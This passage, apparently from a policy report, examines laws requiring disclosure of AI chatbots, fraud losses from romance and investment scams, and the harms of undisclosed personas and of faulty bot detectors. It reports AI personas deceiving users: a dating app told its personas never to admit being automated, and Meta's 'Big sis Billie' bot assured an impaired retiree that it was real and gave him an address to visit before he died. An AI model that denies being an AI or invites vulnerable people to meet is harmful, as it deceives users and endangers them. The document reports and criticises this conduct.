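The support bot is the easiest to bring into compliance, because one sentence of disclosure at the top of the chat would satisfy almost every law in the table. Without it, whether the shop complies depends on where its customers live and how much it sells. A small online shop that violated Maine's law could legally use the same bot in California if the bot only answered questions about deliveries. From January 2027, a company with $600 million in revenue would have to give its Californian customers a notice. If the bot also remembered customers' troubles and chatted about their feelings, the shop might lose the customer-service exemption in SB 243, which covers only bots with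 no other use.

The dating app fits the companion laws closely. Its personas were designed to sustain relationships, its advertisements would have misled a reasonable person, and users received no notice that the personas were automated. The BOT Act's intent requirement is also easier to meet than usual. The operator instructed the personas in writing never to admit to being automated, and users paid to keep talking, so prosecutors could use those instructions to link the deception to a sale.

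The size of the penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. The April network talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. If a tenth of them lived in California and each counted as one violation, the BOT Act would allow penalties of up to $6.25 million, and SB 243 would entitle injured users to at least $2.5 million in total. New York's limit of $15,000 a day would cap the penalty at $210,000 for the same two weeks.

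The gig workers' accounts are harder to classify because a person appeared on the video calls and tapped the suggested replies, so a defendant could argue that those users were talking to a human. This problem does not arise under consumer protection law, because the false statement is in the advertisement. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices of any kind, so it does not need a law about chatbots to pursue an app that advertises human company but mostly supplies software.

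In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with JDI Dating, a British company it had accused of using fake profiles and computer-generated messages to get people to buy subscriptions on its dating sites. JDI agreed to pay $616,165.

The case against Match Group shows where this approach can fail. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed the FTC's claims about messages from fraudsters, citing Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users write. Match settled the remaining claims, about matters such as guarantees and cancellation, for $14 million in 2025. The April studio could not easily use Section 230 as a defence, because it created the personas itself.

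Photographs may soon be another basis for a case. Newsom also signed SB 1050, which requires advertisements to disclose clearly when they prominently feature an AI-generated performer who looks like a real person. In California, a dating app that advertised itself with such AI-generated faces would have to label them.

A scam centre would ignore all these disclosure duties. A trafficked worker who types every message by hand does not violate them, since no AI is involved. The BOT Act might cover a fully automated account, but only if a court treated a fake investment as a purchase of goods or services. SB 243 applies to whoever makes a companion platform available, and a criminal who sends messages over WhatsApp does not run the platform.

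Fraud law covers a scam centre however it divides the work between people and software, because prosecutors have to prove a scheme to take money by deception, not who or what wrote each message. US wire fraud carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years, and prosecutors can add money laundering and human trafficking charges. A $2,500 civil penalty under a disclosure law would add little to that. The main obstacle is reaching suspects and money abroad.

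### Enforcement so far

The BOT Act does not seem to have produced a prominent case in more than seven years. Its narrow test probably explains some of this, and the small penalty and the difficulty of discovering undisclosed bots may also contribute. The companion laws are about a year old at most, and several of the 2026 laws have not yet taken effect, so the lack of prominent cases under them is weaker evidence of failure.

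States have been more willing to use existing laws. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults. ChatGPT is openly an AI, so the alleged deception is different from posing as a person. But the case shows that states can sue an AI company without a disclosure statute, and its outcome may affect how much they rely on general consumer law against undisclosed chatbots.

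### Do these laws bind only the honest?

The usual objection to a notice requirement is that it affects people who were not going to cause much harm. Honest shops will label their bots, companion apps will interrupt customers who already know they are talking to a bot, and scammers will ignore the rule. The laws could even help scammers, because people who get used to seeing notices on chatbots may assume that an account without one belongs to a person.

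This argument is persuasive about the scam centre but less so about the dating app. The app studio was a commercial operator with employees, advertisements, store listings and payment processors, all of which regulators can investigate. A company with assets that wants to stay in the app stores has more to lose from a lawsuit than a scam centre does. Civil penalties might also deter businesses that would never commit outright fraud but are tempted to give a support bot a human name and let customers assume it is a person.

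The enacted laws only partly reach companies around the operator, though supporters also cite that reach in the laws' favor. The EU's marking duty applies directly to companies whose systems generate text, but the duty to notify people falls on the chatbot's provider, which may be the operator itself. SB 243 covers whoever makes the companion platform available, and none of the state laws described here specifically requires an app store to check for notices. The BOT Act draft that gave large platforms a role never became law.

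The laws can still help those companies indirectly. A model supplier or an app store can make compliance a condition of service and remove a customer who breaks it, without having to prove that anyone lost money. But the store has to find out about the violation first, which the April studio had made difficult. The model supplier can find out more easily because it can see an instruction never to admit to being an AI, although legitimate role-play apps may also use such instructions.

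Gausen and colleagues propose a rule that a model must admit to being an AI when asked, which would make the supplier responsible for disclosure. That could help where regulators have no central platform on which to audit notices. The rule goes further than the laws described here, since even Utah's duty to answer falls on the business using the model.

A duty to answer has one practical advantage over a duty to post a notice, which is that if a persona falsely denies being an AI, the recipient has the denial in writing. Proving the denial false would still require the operator's or the supplier's records.

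## What happens to people when detection fails

A persona that no platform or supplier catches can keep writing to its target for months. Police and consumer agencies hear about some cases afterwards from victims, and their annual totals are the best measure of the money lost. Mistaking a real person for a bot also does harm, but no agency counts such cases.

### What victims report losing

Americans reported losing $929 million to romance fraud in 2025, 38% more than the year before, and $8.6 billion to investment fraud, 32% more. These totals are from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and are based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Neither category matches romance-baiting exactly. The romance category includes scams in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble, and a fake romance that ends in a fake investment could be counted in either.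 Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which makes up most of the investment total, is probably the closest match. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to it, and the FBI describes scammers who make contact by text, social media or dating app and then quickly move the conversation to a messaging app.

Losses rise steeply with age. The averages below divide each age group's losses by its number of complaints, and a few very large losses raise them.

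| Age | Romance losses | Average per complaint | Investment losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | $3.1 million | $7,800 | $17 million | $18,900 |
| 20–29 | $25 million | $13,300 | $163 million | $26,700 |
| 30–39 | $42 million | $17,000 | $565 million | $51,400 |
| 40–49 | $75 million | $24,800 | $1.15 billion | $83,900 |
| 50–59 | $131 million | $35,100 | $1.75 billion | $136,900 |
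| 60 and over | $584 million | $57,300 | $3.52 billion | $207,900 |

*The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, about half of it from investment scams. This total can't be added to the FBI's because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI's center. A consumer notice from the FTC (2026) says that romance losses rose 22% to "$1.48 million", which must be a slip for billion. The notice also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, so $1.48 million would mean about 730 victims nationwide, yet the FBI alone received 23,159 romance complaints. The $2,020 is probably a median, since the FBI's complainants lost about $40,000 each on average.

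Fraud losses reported to the FTC by people aged 60 and over rose from $600 million in 2020 to $3 billion in 2025. Investment scams accounted for $1.06 billion of the 2025 total, 42% more than in 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the group's losses (Inland News Today, 2026, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*).

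Research cited in the FTC's testimony found that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The agency estimates that older adults alone lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, including unreported losses, according to *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026). The range is so wide because researchers don't know whether people who lose a lot are more or less likely to report it.

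Britain's Financial Conduct Authority put the country's romance fraud losses for the 2024–25 financial year at £106 million, or about $2 per resident, compared with roughly $2.70 in the FBI's figures.

None of these statistics separates AI personas from human scammers. The FBI labels some complaints as AI-related, and in 2025 these included 626 romance complaints with losses of $19 million (2% of romance losses) and 4,356 investment complaints with losses of $632 million (7% of investment losses). The label covers cloned voices and fake celebrity videos as well as machine-written chat, so some of these cases involved no persona. It also depends on victims noticing the AI, and the FBI believes many do not, so the count would miss the most convincing personas.

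Customers of the April 2026 dating network may be missing from fraud statistics. They made small payments for coins to keep chatting, and unless they learned that their matches were software, they had no reason to complain.

### Who is at greater risk

Feltman, Mwangi and Sugiura, in *Why AI-powered romance scams are harder than ever to spot*, interviewed the criminologist Fangzhou Wang, who thinks elderly people may be among the most vulnerable. Complaints to the FBI support her view for romance fraud. Of the romance complainants who gave an age, 47% were 60 or over, although only about three in ten American adults are that old. For investment fraud the share was 28%, so older people reported it roughly in proportion to their share of the adult population, but they lost more money.

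Older victims must lose more partly because they have more to lose. Novak points out that baby boomers hold about 51% of American wealth, and scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they drop targets who have little money. A large loss is therefore weak evidence that the victim was unusually gullible. Jones and Bergen found no effect of age on how well people identified an AI in text chats, though they tested few people over 65.

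Education doesn't seem to offer much protection. Psychologist Monica Whitty (2018) compared victims of romance scams with people who had never fallen for a mass-marketing fraud. The victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women, and they scored higher on impulsiveness.

Published complaint figures don't show whether loneliness and bereavement, the usual explanations, are why people believe a fake lover. The figures include victims' ages but not whether they lived alone or had recently lost someone. Asking victims afterwards doesn't settle the question, because losing the fake partner could itself have made them lonely. The explanations are still plausible, since a widower, for example, has lost the person most likely to ask who keeps texting him.

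The evidence on illness consists mostly of individual cases. FBI agents found several people who were about to send scammers money meant for serious medical treatment, hoping to quickly earn enough to pay for more of it. A persona that stays in character when a user mentions illness or acute distress, as the personas in the April network did, could be especially harmful to such people. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

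Minors face a different crime, sextortion, in which the offender obtains a sexual picture, often by posing as someone the target's age who wants a relationship, and then threatens to publish it. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025 and referred over 5,700 that involved minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The 5,151 complainants aged 17 or under who reported extortion of any kind lost an average of about $91, but money is a poor measure of the harm. The FBI describes a cycle of shame and fear that often keeps victims from asking for help.

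Sextortion affects adults as well as teenagers. People in their twenties filed 22,061 of the complaints, nearly twice as many as people under 20. People over 60 filed 6,121 and lost the most money. A campaign that reached only schools would miss most of the people who complained. Software could write the friendly opening messages used in sextortion as easily as it writes those used in romance-baiting, but the FBI's figures do not show how often it does.

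### Grief, shame and a second fraud

In *The online dating romance scam*, Whitty and Buchanan (2016) interviewed victims and described a "double hit" of losing both the money and the relationship. For most, losing the relationship hurt more, and some compared it to a death. Few had found a way to cope, partly because family and friends did not understand what they were grieving for. Some could not separate the invented person from the criminal, which Whitty and Buchanan thought left them open to being deceived again.

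Their victims had at least been writing to a human being. Someone who learns that a language model wrote the messages may feel less betrayed, because no person was laughing at them, or more foolish, because nobody was there. We can learn little about this from Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment, because its participants had lost only a week and mostly recognised the AI once they knew to look for it.

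Shame makes it harder to get help. In January 2025 the French broadcaster TF1 withdrew a programme about a woman who had lost €830,000 to criminals who posed as the actor Brad Pitt, using AI-made pictures of him in hospital. Viewers had mocked her online, and other victims who saw the reaction had good reason to stay silent. "No one should feel embarrassed that they're falling for these," Robert Bohls, who runs the FBI's Salt Lake City office, said in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. That is good advice, but it may be hard to follow for people who have hidden a relationship from their family for months.

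Some victims are at risk of suicide. In 2025, the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were caught up in cryptocurrency investment fraud, and agents referred 38 of them, about 1%, for suicide intervention. Victims who discover the fraud alone have no trained agent to refer them for help.

A second fraud often follows the first. Fake law firms and recovery agents offer to get the money back for a fee, and some impersonate the FBI's complaint center. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that total can include losses from the original scam. People over 60 filed about a quarter of the complaints.

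Recovery scams also make genuine help look suspicious. An FBI agent who calls a victim is a stranger who knows about the lost money and offers help, just as a recovery scammer does at first. A victim can check the agent's identity by calling the field office at its published number, and a real agent will not ask for payment.

### A retiree and a labelled chatbot

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook from New Jersey, began packing to visit a friend in New York. His wife was alarmed because he had suffered a stroke years earlier, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and had not lived in New York for decades. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this in August, using the family's account and a transcript of the chats.

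The friend was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta ran on Facebook Messenger. Billie flirted with Wongbandue, repeatedly assured him that she was real, and gave him a New York street address and apartment number. His family tried to keep him at home and called the police, who said they could not stop him from leaving. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick while hurrying in the dark with his bag to catch the train. He injured his head and neck and died after three days on life support.

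Meta had labelled the bot with a notice at the top of the chat saying that AI generated the messages, and with the letters "AI" under Billie's name. But a blue check mark, which normally signals an authentic profile, appeared under the name too, and the notice scrolled off the screen after a few messages. Horwitz found that Meta's internal standards did not forbid its bots from telling users they were real or proposing to meet in person. When he tried the bot months after the death, it was still suggesting dates.

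Billie differed from a covert persona because Meta openly ran the bot and nobody was trying to steal from Wongbandue. A detector would have added nothing, since a healthy user who wondered about Billie could have scrolled up to the label and learned it was a bot. After the death, the family knew which company to question, whereas a customer of the April network would struggle to find out who had run it.

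The difference mattered much less to Wongbandue during the conversation. The bot's messages contradicted the label, and he believed them. A model that disclosed it was an AI whenever a user asked, as Gausen and colleagues propose, might have helped him more than a notice he could no longer see, but only if he had asked clearly and understood the answer. His case also suggests that labels give weak protection to people with cognitive impairments, and that a company has to control what its character claims and invites people to do.

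### Real people taken for bots

The best evidence on who gets wrongly flagged concerns people writing in a second language. In Weixin Liang's 2023 experiment, seven detectors flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written, but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. Of the 91 non-native essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. Those detectors are old, and essays are not chat messages, so the numbers will not carry over to a dating app, though the gap between groups might.

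An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose a platform measures a false positive rate of 1%, and 5% of its users write in a second language. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of those users and about 0.5% of everyone else, the average is still 1%. Half of the wrongly flagged people would be second-language writers, who would be 19 times as likely as other users to be wrongly flagged. Meta's published error figures and WhatsApp's appeal counts do not separate users by language, so outsiders can't check for this.

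Tests by Karr and colleagues suggested that people who use writing aids face a related risk. If a dater with dyslexia runs every message through a chatbot, a detector may correctly flag the text. The harm comes from treating the text as proof that the account is automated.

There is hardly any evidence on how detection errors affect people with many new contacts, such as estate agents, recruiters and anyone who has just moved abroad. Behavioural detectors look for the same habits these people have. Katyal's study could not measure their risk of being wrongly flagged, because few of his human accounts resembled an ordinary newcomer.

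Vendors have made the problem worse by overstating what their products can do. In 2025, the FTC issued an order against Workado for misrepresenting the accuracy of its AI-text detector. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing on general writing had found 53%, so anyone who used the product to confront a suspicious match would have been relying on little more than a guess.

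People can mistake each other for bots without any detection software. In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, participants judged 28% of their human teammates to be AI. On a dating app, someone who decides a match is a bot usually just stops replying. The match may never learn why and has nobody to appeal to.

A banned user can at least appeal, but they must notice the form, understand the rule and argue their case in writing, which is hardest for people who struggle with the language. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer a free complaints procedure and forbids them to decide complaints by software alone. Its definition of an online platform excludes private messaging between a limited number of people, so users of a dating app have a stronger right to human review than users of a messaging app.

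### Warnings

Tan and colleagues tested their system, which shows users what a scammer would probably write next. They had 78 volunteers each judge eight conversations, four of them scams. Of the volunteers, 36 had no help, and 42 saw a scam score and the predicted scam message. Those with help judged 95.2% of the conversations correctly and missed 3% of the scams. Those without it judged 89.6% correctly and missed 12% of the scams.

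A little more than half of the gain in accuracy probably came from one fake job offer. Only 64% of unaided participants recognised it, and help raised that rate by 23 to 31 percentage points. Without help, participants spotted 94% to 99% of the romance, investment and fake-authority scams. These scams were already in progress, though, and someone reading a stranger's chat for a survey has no feelings for the sender.

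Tan and colleagues also concluded that the people most at risk were often the least receptive to AI help, but this finding concerns participants under 25. They were about 22 points worse than those aged 25 to 44 at recognising the fake job offer, and an estimated 84 points less likely to call the AI's messages helpful in that scenario. The size of the second estimate is unreliable because it rests on one scenario and at most 42 people, only some of them under 25. Participants over 44 seemed less likely to find the help useful in the romance scenario, but that effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for education and other differences. The study did not measure loneliness or bereavement.

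Young participants who had the AI's help did better than those who had none, even though they tended to dismiss it. Tan and colleagues suspect they dismissed it out of overconfidence. If so, designers should judge a warning more by what people do after seeing it than by whether they like it.

The researchers gave the system ideal conditions by setting the scam scores by hand, knowing the right answers, and basing the predicted messages on what the scammer in each scenario wrote next. When they tested a real model on 20 volunteers' own conversations, it produced a fitting scam-like reply in 14 of 16 scams, but also in 4 of 14 honest conversations, where a match could cause needless suspicion. In a further experiment, a reasoning model judged each conversation and explained its verdict. People who saw the explanations were right 93.5% of the time, and those who did not were right 95.1% of the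 time, so the explanations did not improve accuracy.

Warnings probably work best in the first days, before the target has a relationship to defend. Tan and colleagues cite cases in which bank employees tried and failed to talk customers out of paying probable fraudsters. The Financial Conduct Authority's 2025 review of romance fraud found that banks had missed warning signs, but also that some victims hid the real reason for their payments. A warning that asks "Is this payment for an investment?" does not help if the scammer has already told the victim how to answer.

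### Delays and calls

Delaying a payment gives the customer time to think and the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A mistaken delay does little harm to most people, though it could be serious for someone completing a house purchase. A bank can accept many more mistakes when delaying payments than when closing accounts, by the same reasoning used to set thresholds for platforms.

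Fast action can also save money that has already left a victim's account. The FBI asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, and in 2025 its requests stopped $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted theft, or 58%. For victims over 60 the share was about half. But the method is rarely used for romance-baiting. Of the 642 requests for older victims, only 64 concerned investment fraud, a category in which people of that age filed 16,926 complaints. Most were for technical-support scams, account takeovers and forged business emails, which victims tend to notice within days. A romance-baiting victim may take months, and about 84% of investment losses involved cryptocurrency, which a bank cannot freeze once it has been moved on.

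The most promising results come from people calling victims who do not yet realise they are being cheated. In Operation Level Up, FBI and Secret Service agents identify and notify victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. Of the 3,780 people they notified in 2025, 78% were unaware of the fraud. Agents stopped one from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and another from selling her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that the year's calls saved $226 million, or about $60,000 per person notified.

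That estimate could be well off because it relies on an assumption about what victims would otherwise have lost, and there was no comparison group. Some would have run out of money or grown suspicious anyway. Still, 78% is striking in a group whose members had been sending money to criminals. It implies that if investigators wait for victims to come forward, they will miss people whose savings could still be protected. The operation works only where investigators can find the victims. The FBI says it uses complaint data, so one victim's report can lead agents to others who never complained.

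A relative or friend might do the same at no cost to the state, and American brokerages have to ask customers to name a trusted contact. The contact can help more easily if they know something about the relationship. Wongbandue's family saw that he was in danger and tried hard to stop him, but they did not know whom he was going to meet. People have a better chance if they agree in advance to show a friend the messages from any new online relationship before sending money, because the friend can read them before the persona has given reasons to keep them private.

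Once they discover the fraud, victims need their money traced quickly, a warning about recovery scams, and somebody who will not ridicule them. Britain also requires banks to reimburse many victims of authorised transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers payments to somebody else's account, so it generally excludes victims who follow the usual romance-baiting instructions to move money to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and send it on from there.
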